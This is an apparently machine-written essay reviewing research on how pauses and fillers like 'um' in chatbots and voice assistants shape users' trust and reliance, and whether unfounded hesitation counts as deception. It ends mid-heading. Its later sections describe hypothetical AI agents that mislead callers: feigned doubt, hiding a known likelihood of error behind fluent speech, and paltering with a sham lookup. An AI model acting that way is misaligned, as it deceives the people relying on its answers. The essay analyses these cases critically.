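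The confusion about trust is understandable, because Tan and colleagues advise developers that they can use timing to influence trust, although their own ratings don't support this. A system can seem more thoughtful without people believing more of what it tells them. The results better support what Tan told Washington Square News (2026), that a designer could make a model seem more powerful just by slowing it down.

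### From text to speech

The experiment shows that people can take a machine's silence for thought even without an "um" or a voice. Removing every "um" from a voice assistant therefore won't necessarily prevent this inference.

It can't show how long a spoken pause should be to have this effect. Nine seconds is a fairly ordinary wait for a page of text, but a very long silence on the phone. Tan and colleagues cite a 1968 estimate that a pause of about four seconds can disrupt a conversation. The participant who thought their internet had failed was using a screen. A caller has no pulsing cursor to look at, and so has better reason to think the line is dead after 20 seconds of silence.

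Text also gives people more to judge than the delay. Participants in the study could reread an answer, copy part of it and see whether it helped with the task. A listener hears an answer once, often without time to examine it, so the timing could matter more in speech. The wait also takes up a larger share of a short spoken exchange. In the study, a 500-token answer took another 20 seconds to appear after the first word, so delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds led to full times of 22, 29 and 40 seconds. If a one-sentence spoken answer came after 9 seconds, most of the total time would be waiting.

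A spoken delay can include words or sounds that suggest how to interpret it. "Let me think" suggests thought, while "uh ... limes?" suggests doubt. A silent delay in a text chat has no such cues, so the reader could interpret it either way.

### Slow people and slow algorithms

In seven studies with 1,928 participants, Efendić and colleagues found that people generally thought less of an algorithm's prediction if it came slowly, but more of a person's. This is almost the opposite of what the press reported about Tan's chatbot.

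In the first two studies, participants imagined working in university admissions or in sales, where they consulted either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast. The scenarios described some predictions as arriving "immediately", or in similar terms, and others as arriving "after a long pause". Participants rated the colleague's slow predictions as more accurate than the quick ones and said they would be more willing to use them. They rated StatCast's slow predictions as less accurate than its quick ones and said they would be less willing to use them.

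A third study, with 486 people, examined the reason. About 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. Participants believed that slow answers took more effort in both cases, but they associated effort with accuracy only for the person. On a seven-point scale, they rated the colleague's quick predictions 3.34 and slow ones 4.85. They rated StatCast's quick predictions 4.91 and slow ones 4.69.

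Slowness raised the colleague's rating by a point and a half but lowered the algorithm's by only about a fifth of a point. The question was how accurate the prediction was "given" the delayed or quick response. That wording drew attention to the timing and could have exaggerated both effects.

Efendić and colleagues point out that if participants had taken the delay as a sign of doubt, they should have preferred the colleague's quick predictions. Brennan and Williams's listeners did take late answers as a sign that the speaker knew less, but those speakers were answering trivia questions, where people either know the answer or have to search their memory for it. A prediction of next year's sales has to be worked out, so a colleague who answers immediately may not have tried.

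To test this directly, the researchers told participants in two more experiments how hard each prediction was. Easy predictions were based on nine or ten pieces of information, and difficult ones on only one or two. For difficult predictions, people rated slow answers as more accurate than quick ones. For easy predictions, they rated slow answers as less accurate in one experiment, and speed made no difference in the other.

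This supports the idea that expected difficulty determines how people interpret a delay, but it doesn't explain everything, because slowness helped human predictors more than algorithms even when the difficulty was stated. Participants may have believed that an "easy" prediction was even easier for a computer, or suspected that a slow program was faulty. Efendić and colleagues suggest that later research examine the second possibility.

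The effect on algorithms grew with repetition. In an experiment on English football, one group saw 12 predictions that the algorithm StatCast had supposedly made quickly, and another saw 12 it had supposedly made slowly. After one prediction, the slow algorithm was rated lower than the fast one (4.33 against 4.77), and by the twelfth the gap had widened (3.96 against 4.74).

Response time also affected choices involving money. In the last study, 200 people saw response times of roughly 1 to 3 seconds for some football predictions and 11 to 13 seconds for others. Each picked three predictions and earned five pence for every one that came true. Of the 600 predictions picked, 381 (63.5%) were fast. Americans, who were less familiar with the league, picked fast predictions more often (67.6%) than Britons did (59.3%), which suggests that people rely more on timing when they have less other information.

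Participants in these studies read about the delay rather than waiting themselves. It was described as "an extended period of time" or given as a number of seconds. Someone who reads about a delay can consider what it implies about the algorithm without being bored by it, while someone who sits through nine seconds of silence may hardly think about it. Tan's participants who did not notice their delay could not have reasoned about it as Efendić's participants did.

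### Why a wait helps one machine and hurts another

Efendić and colleagues' explanation is consistent with Tan's result. If delays count against a machine when the task seems easy for it, they could count in its favor when the task seems hard. People may have thought that advising a friend on whether to become an artist, unlike doing a calculation, should take a chatbot some time. This is only a plausible guess, because Tan and colleagues didn't ask participants how difficult they thought the tasks were for GPT-4o.

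Perceived difficulty could also explain the finding in the title of Park, Barber and colleagues' 2019 paper, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*. They were interested in algorithms that help people make important decisions, such as whether to grant parole. Someone who considers that a hard judgment may want the algorithm to take longer. But difficulty can't be the only factor, since Efendić and colleagues report an additional study in which people judged slow predictions from an algorithm of average expertise to be more accurate. The penalty for slow algorithms is therefore less consistent than the title of Efendić and colleagues' paper implies.

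People's expectations also depend on the machines they have used. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2022), 202 people used a chatbot that replied either instantly or after a delay. The delay strengthened social presence, a feeling of human contact, among people who had never used a chatbot and weakened it among those who had. Social presence in turn affected whether people wanted to use the chatbot, so the delay made novices more interested in using it and experienced users less interested.

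Gnewuch and colleagues explain this by what each group was used to. Novices could only compare the chatbot with people, who need time to read a message and type a reply. Experienced users knew that chatbots could respond at once. The airline Lufthansa delayed the replies of its chatbot Mildred because customers had complained that it answered unnaturally fast.

This seems to conflict with Tan's result, because all of Tan's participants used AI regularly and none of the ratings fell significantly after a longer wait. But users' experience with chatbots had changed by then. The chatbots Gnewuch and colleagues described could answer almost instantly, so a delay looked out of place. People who have since chosen between a quick model and a slower one that reasons more carefully may have learned to associate waiting with better answers. If so, the effect of a delay will keep changing as chatbots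 do, and an experiment from 2020 is a poor guide to how users in 2026 will interpret one.

The two experiments also measured different things. A person can find a chatbot less human because it replies slowly, yet still think its answer was carefully prepared.

Showing people what the wait is for may reduce the guesswork. Gnewuch and colleagues cite Buell and Norton (2011) for the finding that website delays can help by signaling the effort put into a recommendation. Tan and colleagues found that silent waits did not change trust ratings, but they mention a 2024 experiment in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increased trust. Such a message may help because it rules out less flattering explanations, such as a broken connection.

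For a voice system, this suggests that people's reaction to a pause will often depend on the question. A caller who asks when the next train leaves probably thinks a computer should know, so a pause could sound like a fault. The same caller might find a pause reassuring when asking for help with a difficult letter to a landlord. The system could be equally likely to be right in both cases. A developer who adds a fixed delay to every answer will therefore raise people's opinion of some answers and lower their opinion of others, regardless of which are correct.

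### When a slow answer sounds like a lie

Ziano and Wang found that people judge slower answers as less sincere. In their example, a friend who pauses before praising the food seems less sincere than one who answers at once. They ran 14 experiments with 7,565 participants in total, covering settings from everyday conversation to police interrogation. Some participants listened to recordings with delays of up to ten seconds, some watched videos of people accused of a crime, and others read descriptions.

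Ziano and Wang argue that this happens because listeners imagine the speaker holding back the truth or making up an alternative. To test this, they also varied whether participants thought a speaker was doing these things, without changing how quickly the speaker answered.

A delay did less to make a speaker seem insincere when it could come from mental effort, such as recalling an event from long ago. ScienceAlert's *A slower response makes you come across more insincere psychologists say* reports that participants then thought the person was "hesitating to find the truth". The effect was also smaller when the answer was socially undesirable, such as admitting to disliking the food, presumably because someone using the pause to invent an answer would have given a compliment.

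According to Inverse, the effect shrank by about half but didn't disappear when Ziano and Wang told participants to ignore response speed. A juror who knows that a slow answer proves nothing could still be influenced by it.

Fillers can raise the same suspicion. According to Barr, Fox Tree (2002) found that listeners judge honesty from disfluency. Loy and colleagues (2017) measured how quickly they do this. Participants heard a speaker say where a prize was hidden and had to decide whether to believe it. They tended to look and move the mouse toward the named place when the speaker was fluent, but toward the other place when the speaker was disfluent. The difference appeared soon after they heard the place named. However, these listeners expected lies because deceiving them was part of the game. In Kirkland and colleagues' lecture clips, where speakers had no reason to lie, fillers alone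 had no overall effect on how sincere speakers sounded.

Whether listeners take a pause as a sign of lying depends on whether there is a motive to lie, much as whether they take it as a sign of thought depends on whether the question needs thought. A pause before "your table is booked for seven" gives little reason to infer either. A pause before "no, we don't sell your data" gives more reason to suspect a lie, even if both pauses have the same length and cause, such as a slow connection to the server that generates the speech.

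### What liars do

The suspicion that a delayed answer is a lie has some basis in how people behave. Ziano and Wang review laboratory and field studies in which people took longer to answer when they were lying. A liar has to keep two versions in mind and suppress the true one, which comes to mind more easily.

But this is a difference between averages. Honest people also pause, because they are distracted, want to be accurate or are afraid of being misunderstood. Ziano and Wang worry that an innocent suspect who takes time to think will seem guilty. When most people are telling the truth, a cue that is somewhat more common among liars will still often come from someone honest.

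Listeners may also disagree about how to interpret a delay. Ziano and Wang note that earlier research had found only a weak correlation (0.18) between response speed and perceived sincerity, and that its direction varied between studies, with slower answers seeming more sincere in one. Many of these studies were small or only measured correlations, so Ziano and Wang's experiments are better evidence that delay itself affects perceived sincerity. The conflicting earlier results could still reflect real differences between situations, such as how hard the questions were.

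Listeners who take "um" as a sign of lying may have it backwards. Arciuli and colleagues (2010) compared true and false statements of opinion by the same people and found fewer "ums" in the false ones. This would be surprising if lying simply made speech harder. One possible explanation is that speakers have some control over their fillers, and liars use it to appear honest.

A single laboratory experiment can't establish this for every kind of lie. People who invent a false opinion for a researcher have little at stake, and a suspect under interrogation might behave differently. Still, the experiment doesn't support treating an "um" as a sign of lying. It is also a reason to treat fillers and silent delays separately, since lying could delay an answer while reducing the number of "ums" in it.

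### A synthetic voice turns down lunch

Kock (2007), in *Enhancing Synthetic Speech with Filled Pauses*, tested whether "uh" affects how honest a synthetic voice sounds. In this graduation project, 63 online participants listened to short Dutch exchanges in which someone turned down a request. In one, a person suggests having lunch together and the other replies, "No. I've already had lunch." The voice came from software that joins small pieces of recorded speech, and was easy to recognize as artificial.

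Participants heard each reply with and without an "uh" of about a third of a second. They said which version was friendlier, then which sounded more like an excuse or, in the coffee exchange, more like a lie. For the second question, they mostly chose the version without the "uh", although Kock had thought an "uh" might suggest that the speaker was playing for time to invent an excuse.

| Reply in the synthetic voice | Fluent version more suspect | Version with "uh" more suspect | No difference |
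|---|---|---|---|
| Declining lunch | 80% | 4% | 14% |
| Declining coffee | 47% | 2% | 50% |
| Refusing a lift home | 78% | 14% | 7% |

Recordings of a human voice produced similar results, though only about 20 people judged each one. In this experiment, the synthetic "uh" apparently had much the same effect as a real one.

This seems to contradict Ziano and Wang, but they tested delays, while Kock tested a short sound and used only refusals as replies. People usually soften refusals. Someone who answers a lunch invitation with an immediate "No" sounds as if they had decided before they heard it, and the explanation that follows can sound like an excuse. Ziano and Wang found that slowness reduces perceived sincerity less when the answer is socially undesirable, and a refusal is mildly undesirable. This explains why hesitant refusals would arouse less suspicion, but not why people would prefer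 them.

The order of the questions could account for some of the rest. Participants had just compared the same two replies for friendliness, and most had found the version with "uh" friendlier for lunch and coffee, so they may have been reluctant to call it a lie. But friendliness can't explain everything. For the lift home, the most common answer was that the two versions were equally friendly, and 78% still thought the fluent refusal sounded more like an excuse.

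The result comes from only three exchanges, so it is weak evidence about synthetic voices in general. But it does show that fillers, which make a robot seem unsure whether it sees limes, can also make a refusal seem more honest. A developer can't predict whether fillers will make a voice sound trustworthy or evasive without considering what it is saying.

### Copying a cue that was already wrong

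If "um" doesn't indicate lying in people, listeners don't lose a reliable sign of lying when a machine says it at random. A listener who suspects a machine of lying because it says "um" would make the same mistake about a person.

Treating "um" as a sign of lying may even cause a smaller error with a machine than with a person. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the statements a listener hears from people are lies, and the listener believes that "um" is twice as common in lies as in true statements. Hearing "um" then raises the listener's odds of a lie from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. If "um" is really half as common in people's lies, the correct probability is 11%, so the listener's estimate is 22 points too high. If 20% of a machine's statements are false and it says "um" at random, the correct probability stays at 20%, and the same estimate is only 13 points too high.

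Listeners who take an "um" as a sign of thought or lying would still hold that belief if the "um" were removed, and they might then trust fluent statements too much. The error isn't made harmless by the fact that people already make it about each other. A phone system can prompt it in thousands of calls a day and, unlike a nervous witness, could have been designed not to sound evasive.

People tend to answer more slowly when they lie, though the pattern is weak. It doesn't apply to a booking system that pauses for three seconds to search a calendar, but a caller may still become suspicious. The system can give the caller an innocent explanation by saying what the delay is for, as OpenAI recommends for its preambles. In Ziano and Wang's experiments, listeners were less suspicious of a slow answer when they had an innocent explanation for it.

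## Whether listeners discount the cue, and what it does to reliance

If a voice system's "ums" are uninformative, callers might learn to ignore them. They would have to keep track of who is speaking and what that speaker finds difficult, notice that this speaker's "um" doesn't predict errors, and then stop treating it as a warning, at least from that speaker. If they do all three, decorative hesitation will mislead new users for a while and do little harm afterwards.

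There is good evidence for the first step and some for the other two. But nearly all of it concerns which word a listener expects next, and a person could stop using "um" to predict words and still hear it as a sign of doubt.

### Who is speaking

Jennifer Arnold, Carla Hudson Kam and Michael Tanenhaus (2007) showed people pictures of everyday objects, such as an ice-cream cone, and odd shapes with no name. A recorded voice told them to click on a picture, either fluently or with a hesitation, as in "click on thee uh red ...". An eye tracker recorded where they looked before they heard which one to click. After the hesitation, people looked more at the nameless shape, presumably because it would be harder to describe.

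Arnold and colleagues then repeated the experiment, except that they told a new group of listeners that the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognize even simple objects. Such a speaker might hesitate before "ice-cream cone" too, and these listeners no longer preferred the nameless shape. *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* cites this result among several in which listeners' beliefs about a speaker's reliability or expertise changed how they understood what the speaker said.

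Listeners also track what is new to a particular speaker. Barr and Seyfeddinipur had 92 students listen to descriptions of abstract images and click on the right one while software followed the mouse. Before each test, a man or a woman had described one of the two images on the screen twice but never the other. The woman then began a new description with either an "um" or a cough or sniffle, and the delay before her first word was the same in both cases.

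When the woman had given the earlier descriptions, students moved the cursor an average of 11% of the way toward the new image after "um" and 1% after the noise. When the man had given them, the averages were 1% after "um" and 4% after the noise, which did not differ significantly. Both images were then new to the woman, so her "um" was no reason to expect one over the other. In both cases the students had heard one of the images described twice, so they must have been considering what was new to the woman.

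People can also discount hesitations from a whole class of speakers from the start. In *Native ‘um’s elicit prediction of low-frequency referents, but non-native ‘um’s do not* (Bosker, Quené and colleagues, 2014), 35 Dutch listeners saw pairs of pictures, one of an object with a common name, such as a hand, and one of an object with a rare name, such as a sewing machine. When a native speaker said "click on uh", they looked toward the object with the rare name. Another 36 listeners heard a Romanian woman with a strong accent, who knew only a little Dutch and had imitated the native recordings sentence by sentence. They showed no such preference when she said "uh".

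Bosker and colleagues think listeners discount second-language speakers' hesitations because they know from experience that these speakers hesitate before ordinary words as well as rare ones. Someone who regards a voice assistant as an equally unusual speaker might discount its hesitations too, without learning anything about that assistant.

### Learning a new pattern

The second and third steps require listeners to change their expectations as they listen. *Counting 'uhm's* (Bosker, van Os and colleagues, 2019) tested this by reversing the usual pattern for half of the listeners. Thirty Dutch people followed 120 spoken instructions, half of which contained an "uh". For 15 people, the "uh" always came before a rare word like "igloo", and for the other 15 it always came before a common word like "hand".

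The second group at first looked toward the rare object when they heard "uh", as people normally do, but later in the session they looked toward the common one. A second experiment, with 37 people, produced the same reversal without repeating any pictures, so the listeners had not simply come to associate "uh" with particular objects. Nobody in the first experiment reported noticing the pattern, and the researchers excluded the three people in the second who did.

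This is the best evidence for the hopeful argument, because it shows adults replacing a lifelong expectation in a single session. But a third experiment, in which thirty people heard the Romanian speaker instead, found a limit. Those who heard her say "uh" before rare words gradually came to expect a rare word after an "uh", while those who heard the reversed pattern did not learn it. Listeners who already believe that a speaker hesitates oddly may be slow to learn what that speaker's hesitation predicts. If people think of machines this way, they might dismiss an assistant's "ums" early on and never notice a useful pattern, such as "ums" that accompany more reliable answers because the assistant is looking them up.

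A perfect reversal is also easier to learn than the absence of any pattern. When "uh" always comes before a common word, every example fits the same rule. A decorative "um" comes before all sorts of answers, so some examples will seem to confirm the old expectation. Most earlier eye-tracking experiments similarly placed "uh" before easy and difficult objects equally often. Bosker and colleagues note that researchers mostly did not report the expectation weakening over those sessions, though few tested for it. The clearest exception comes from five-year-olds, who expected a hesitating talker to name something in a color the talker disliked. This expectation faded slightly, and faster when the researchers added more counterexamples.

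All the speakers in these experiments were human. The older synthetic "uhs" that Dall and colleagues used didn't help listeners catch the next word in the first place, so researchers would need to repeat the learning experiments with a current synthetic voice.

### Why it may take longer with a machine

In the Dutch experiments, listeners found out almost immediately, and with certainty, whether they had guessed right, because the "uh" lasted less than a second and the speaker then named the object, a hand or an igloo. Someone who asks a voice assistant about a side effect or a tax deadline may never find out whether the answer was right, and without that feedback they can't notice that "um" fails to predict errors.

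How many answers would they have to check? Suppose a listener is trying to work out whether a machine hesitates like the person in the worked example, whose "um" quadrupled the odds of an error, or at random. Both get 20% of answers wrong and say "um" before 24% of them. A wrong fluent answer is 1.9 times as likely from the random machine, and a right answer after "um" is 1.6 times as likely. The other two outcomes point the other way. The average strength of the evidence from one checked answer, in natural logarithms, is

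0.152 ln 1.9 + 0.192 ln 1.6 + 0.048 ln 0.4 + 0.608 ln 0.894 ≈ 0.076

A listener who starts at even odds therefore needs about 40 checked answers (ln 20 ÷ 0.076) to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the "ums" are random. Someone who checks one answer in ten would need to ask about 400 questions. Both figures assume the listener remembers every result and knows exactly which two patterns to compare. Anyone who began with a strong belief that "um" means doubt would need more.

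People are also unlikely to check hesitant and fluent answers equally often. A listener who believes that "um" signals an error will mostly check the hesitant ones. They would find 20% of them wrong instead of the 50% they expected. The machine might hesitate at random, or it might be more accurate than they thought and still hesitate when it is least reliable. To find out which, they would also have to check the fluent answers, which they feel least need to check.

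Whatever a listener learns may also go out of date. A ChatGPT user used to one voice can switch to another that hesitates more or less. A company can change the model behind its phone agent, or its instructions for when to say "um", without telling callers. The students in Barr and Seyfeddinipur's experiment adjusted to a change of speaker within one trial, but the speaker's name appeared on the screen each time. Listeners get no such warning when a new model uses the old voice.

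Knowing the real reason for a hesitation may not make listeners discount it either. In another of Arnold and colleagues' experiments, a loud noise or beep sometimes gave the speaker an obvious reason to be distracted. Listeners later agreed on a questionnaire that the noise had been distracting, but there was no evidence that they took this into account as they listened. After an "uh", they still expected something hard to describe.

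Barr and Seyfeddinipur offer two explanations. The distraction came within a second of the hesitation, so listeners may not have had time to connect the two. Or listeners may reason that a speaker who stops for a passing plane everyone can hear has no need to say "um", so the "um" must be about something else. If the second explanation is right, a caller who knows that a system is searching a calendar could still take an "um" that covers the delay as a sign of some further difficulty.

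The reaction may also be partly automatic. Caddy knew that ChatGPT's hesitation wasn't genuine and still found herself talking to it more naturally, and the people whom Ziano and Wang told to ignore slow answers only partly managed to. But the Dutch listeners changed their reaction without noticing, by repeatedly hearing what came after "uh". This suggests that a notice saying "this assistant's pauses are for style" would do less than regular feedback about which answers were right, though feedback is much harder to provide.

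The players in Jacka and colleagues' picture game may have learned to discount the agent's "ums", or they may never have taken them as a sign of doubt.

### From hearing doubt to acting on it

Reliance means acting on what a system says. People can think a voice sounds unsure and follow its advice anyway, or trust it in general and ignore a particular answer. Most experiments on synthetic hesitation measured only listeners' impressions, so the closest evidence about reliance comes from studies of other signs of uncertainty.

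In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) tested written expressions of doubt by having 404 people answer medical questions with or without help from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they did better because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

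This is good evidence that a sign of doubt can change what people do, and that small differences in the sign matter. But listeners have to infer doubt from "um", which doesn't state it outright as "I'm not sure" does. A person who hears "um" before an answer about a drug could instead think that the assistant is looking the drug up.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, measured two gaps between people and a model. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's written answers and the model's own confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers rewrote the explanations so that their wording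 matched the model's internal confidence.

Longer explanations also made people more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate, so people were relying on a cue unrelated to accuracy. Decorative hesitation could lower confidence for equally little reason, but this experiment involved only text and can't show whether it does.

Stokes and colleagues did use synthetic speech in the experiments in *From Delays to Densities*. Participants ran a road maintenance company and decided on each of 12 nights whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget, and if unsalted roads froze, the loss was $3,000. Salting made sense whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three, because the expected loss from freezing was then at least the cost of salting. Participants got the temperature forecast as speech, text or a chart, and earned a small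 bonus for the money they had left.

In the first experiment, with 109 people, those who heard the forecast trusted it most, rating it 9 to 17% higher than people rated the text. But they made riskier decisions than people who saw a chart, more often leaving the roads unsalted when they should have salted them.

Some forecasts also sounded less certain. The voice paused for 0.2 seconds before each number, slowed down on the numbers and on words like "might", and lowered its pitch slightly. A second experiment separated the hedging words from the changes in delivery and added a version with a questioning tone. Of its 396 participants, 128 heard speech. None of this measurably affected listeners' decisions, confidence or trust. When Stokes and colleagues combined the results for speech, text and charts, vaguer forecasts led to more cautious decisions in the second experiment but not in the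 first.

In pilot tests, other participants had ranked some of the altered recordings as vaguer. Evidently, people can hear a difference when asked to compare recordings and still not act on it when making a decision, so the rating experiments with "um" may not predict behavior. But the result doesn't rule out an effect of spoken hesitation on reliance, because the pauses were very short, there were no fillers, and the voice stated the range of likely temperatures in numbers. Someone told there is a 50% chance of a temperature between 31 and 33 degrees has little need to judge the uncertainty from a pause.

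A follow-up, *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), gave 218 people the same task with six synthetic voices instead of one. The spoken forecasts came with a chart that had no temperature scale, so that people had to use the speech. Speech again led to riskier decisions, but this time people did not trust it more. The choice of voice mattered little. All six voices paused and slowed down in the same way, so the experiment could not test the effect of hesitation. Participants also never learned whether the roads had frozen, so they could not find out how far to trust what they heard.

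### An experiment on right and wrong answers

None of these reliance experiments both varied fillers in a spoken assistant and recorded separately how often people accepted its right and wrong answers. Separate counts matter because a fall in overall reliance can look like sensible caution even when most of the extra rejections are of right answers. Suppose people accept 90% of fluent answers and 70% of those that begin with "um". Overall acceptance then falls by the same amount for the random machine and the person in the worked example. But the machine's "ums" lead people to reject about one extra wrong answer and four extra right ones, while the person's "ums", half of which come before wrong answers, lead them to reject 2.4 more of each.

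An experiment could test this by having people answer factual questions, hear a voice assistant's answer to each one, and then decide whether to keep their own answer or switch, earning money for each correct final answer. One group would hear a fluent assistant, a second would hear "um" at random, and a third would hear the same number of "ums" placed mostly before errors. A fourth group could hear silent pauses as long as the "ums", to separate the effect of the sound from the effect of the delay. The assistant's wording and accuracy would otherwise be the same for every group.

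To measure learning, the researchers could tell half of each group after every question whether the assistant had been right. If people in the random group who got this feedback gradually came to accept as many hesitant answers as fluent ones, and those without it did not, the hopeful argument would hold only where users can see errors. Based on the calculation above, even an ideal listener would probably need at least 40 questions with feedback to be fairly sure, so a session of 100 or more would be reasonable.

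The researchers could then switch everyone to recordings of a person who hesitates before likely errors. If people who had heard the random "ums" paid less attention to this person's hesitation than people who had heard the fluent assistant, they would have learned from the machine to discount hesitation in a person too.

### Three harms

The experiment needs both parts because misleading hesitation can do different kinds of harm, and reducing one can increase another. The most obvious harm is that people doubt true statements. A caller who hears "your appointment is, um, on Thursday" may phone back to check, or turn up on the wrong day because they trusted their own memory instead. Often this wastes only a little time, but the harm is greater when someone ignores correct advice they needed to act on quickly.

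People may also trust false statements because they sound fluent, as the listener in the worked example did with the random machine. This mistake is harder to notice than doubting a true answer. Checking would reveal either one, but someone who believes an answer has no reason to check it.

The third harm is that people ignore hesitation when it is informative. Listeners in the 2014 experiment discounted the Romanian speaker's hesitation because of her accent, although her hesitation was as useful as the native speaker's. Across all the trials, her instructions were disfluent for three-quarters of the rare words and only a quarter of the common ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A company that made its assistant hesitate only when it was likely to be wrong could have the same problem with customers who had learned from other assistants to ignore "um".

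The habit of ignoring hesitation could spread to people. After months of ignoring an assistant's "ums", a patient might pay less attention to the hesitation when a pharmacist says "it's, um, two tablets a day". Listeners seem to keep separate expectations for separate speakers, which should limit this. But people often can't tell whether a voice on the phone is human, so they may apply what they learned from machines to a person. A listener who ignored the "ums" of the person in the worked example and put the risk of error at 20% every time would be off by an average of 14 points, the same as a listener who took the random machine's "ums" for human ones.

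## Whether unfounded hesitation is deception

A signpost that the wind has turned round misleads drivers, but nobody has deceived them. To call a machine's hesitation deceptive is likewise to say more than that it misleads. The case for saying so runs as follows:

1. Hesitation conveys that a speaker is unsure or thinking.
2. The system is neither unsure nor thinking when it hesitates.
3. Listeners are likely to believe that it is.
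4. The designer knows this and profits from it.
5. So the hesitation deceives listeners.

The objection that unfounded hesitation is deceptive differs from the complaint that Google Duplex passed for a person, because it applies equally to a voice that has introduced itself as a machine.

### Like "um" in a novel

When a novelist gives a character an "um", no reader concludes that the novelist was unsure. A developer could likewise say that a phone agent's fillers are part of its manner, like an accent, and convey nothing about its answers. *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2017) discusses speaking machines in terms of stage magic and performance, which suggests a similar defense. People who go to see a magician expect tricks, so few would complain about being tricked.

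But a convention only works if both sides know about it. Theatergoers have agreed to watch a performance, whereas someone who phones a clinic has not, and when the clinic's human receptionist says "um", it may well mean something. One way to find out whether a caller shares the convention is to tell them that the "um" in "um, Thursday at three" was there for style. If this makes no difference to them, the "um" conveyed nothing, but if they say "Oh, so it definitely is Thursday?", it had conveyed doubt.

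The players in Jacka and colleagues' picture game might not have minded that the agent's hesitation was unfounded, since it didn't lower their opinion of the agent, but the students who heard a robot hesitate before naming fruit probably would have. The defense therefore works for some uses, such as a synthetic actor or OpenAI's brainstorming persona Jules, but is weak for a voice that gives out appointment times.

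### States a machine lacks and states it hides

The claim that the system is not really unsure seems to require a theory of machine minds. The philosopher John Danaher offers a way to think about this in *Robot Betrayal* (2020). By his definition, a robot deceives when it uses a signal in a way that violates the expectations people attach to it, and this serves an ulterior end, the robot's or someone else's. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

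| What the deception is about | Example in Danaher | A case with hesitation |
|---|---|---|
| The outside world | A diagnostic robot misleads a patient about their health to sell them treatment | A sales agent says "um, I think there's one seat left" when there are 40 |
| A state the robot lacks ("superficial state") | A robot cries or expresses concern | An agent says "um" before answers that are as reliable as its others |
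| A state the robot hides ("hidden state") | A robot looks away while a concealed camera records | A system estimates that its answer is probably wrong and delivers it fluently |

Decorative hesitation belongs mainly in the second row, and Danaher argues that cases in that row are usually not deception. He points out that nobody can inspect another person's feelings, so his partner can judge whether he loves her only by his behavior. Biology doesn't settle the matter either, because some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave normally, and we don't dismiss their feelings as fake. Danaher concludes that if a robot behaves consistently and completely as though it has some state, people are justified in treating the state as genuine. He calls this view ethical behaviorism. It conflicts with the view of critics such as Sherry Turkle, who holds that simulated feeling is never feeling.

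Even on this view, a machine that says "um" can deceive, because Danaher also says that a cue can be deceptive if it is inconsistent with the robot's other behavior. Sounding unsure is therefore not enough to make a machine unsure for all practical purposes. Similarly, eyes painted on a robot don't show that it can see, but one could test this by checking whether it can describe what people are wearing. To test for doubt, one could check whether the system hedges after an "um", offers to look again, or gives way when the caller objects. The most important check is whether it gets more of those answers wrong. A machine that places its "ums" at random fails this last check, which can be established without looking for a hidden mental state.

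Signals of deliberation can be checked against a developer's logs, which show whether a program was computing during a pause or waiting for a timer to run out. When Tan and colleagues held back GPT-4o's text for up to 20 seconds, the server had no concept of thoughtfulness, but its records could show that it was holding the text.

Danaher considers it much worse to hide a state than to feign one, especially when the robot serves as a friend or carer. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a market exchange, and thick ones, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty. Hiding a state can be a betrayal in a thick relation. A caller's relation to a clinic's booking line is thin, but someone who talks over their week with an assistant every evening may have something closer to a thick one. Danaher adds that professional duties, like a lawyer's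 to a client, could protect people without requiring anyone to treat a robot as a friend.

On this view, the most serious deception may occur when a system speaks without hesitation. If a voice system estimates a high chance of error in its medical advice but delivers it smoothly anyway, it conceals something the patient needs to know. A system that makes no such estimate isn't hiding anything, though its fluent mistakes mislead the patient just as much.

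### A true signal of a real delay

Another premise of the argument, that the system isn't thinking, is often false. A system that says "hmm" while it searches a calendar is working on the answer, which is the only sense of "thinking" that matters to someone waiting on the phone. The "hmm" accurately signals that the answer will be delayed.

True signals can still deceive, according to an account by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell that Danaher reports. They count paltering, which means distracting someone with an irrelevant truth, as deception. Suppose a caller asks an insurer's agent whether a claim will be paid, when the insurer has already refused it. The agent says "Hmm, let me look into that", runs a two-second search that can't change the outcome, and then gives the refusal. The search was real, but the insurer used it to suggest that somebody was still considering the claim.

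In most lookups, the filler leads the caller to a correct conclusion. When a restaurant's agent says "one sec" and checks for a table, the caller concludes that it is checking. If the caller also concludes that availability is doubtful, the filler has misled them, but the restaurant wasn't using it for that purpose.

### Listeners who know it is a machine

There is some evidence against another objection, that people who know they are talking to software won't believe it is unsure or deep in thought. Students heard doubt in a voice they knew was a robot's, and NYU Tandon says in its account of the delay experiment that people appear to apply the social expectations of conversation to machines even when they know they are talking to one.

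Listeners can reasonably take a machine's pause as a sign of computation, because machines search databases and some take longer over hard problems. A person who knows a lot about AI has more reason than a novice to make this inference. Even listeners who know that a voice is synthetic can't tell from that alone whether a particular pause was added for effect.

In a subtler objection, which Danaher discusses, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel argue that humanlike cues trigger emotional reactions directly, without any reasoning about the other's mind, and so do not "require any false beliefs". Caddy, the journalist who found herself opening up to a ChatGPT voice even though she knew its hesitation wasn't genuine, may be an example. *Exploring the “Banality” of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) uses the terms "banal" and "co-produced" deception, and the second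 fits her case fairly well, because she knowingly went along with the effect.

The objection is weaker when the agent is stating facts. People may warm to a voice without believing anything about it, but a caller who phones back to check an appointment because the agent said "um" evidently thinks the answer might be wrong. If callers did this by reflex, without any such belief, they would waste the same amount of time, but "deception" would be the wrong word.

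### Who intends it, and who profits

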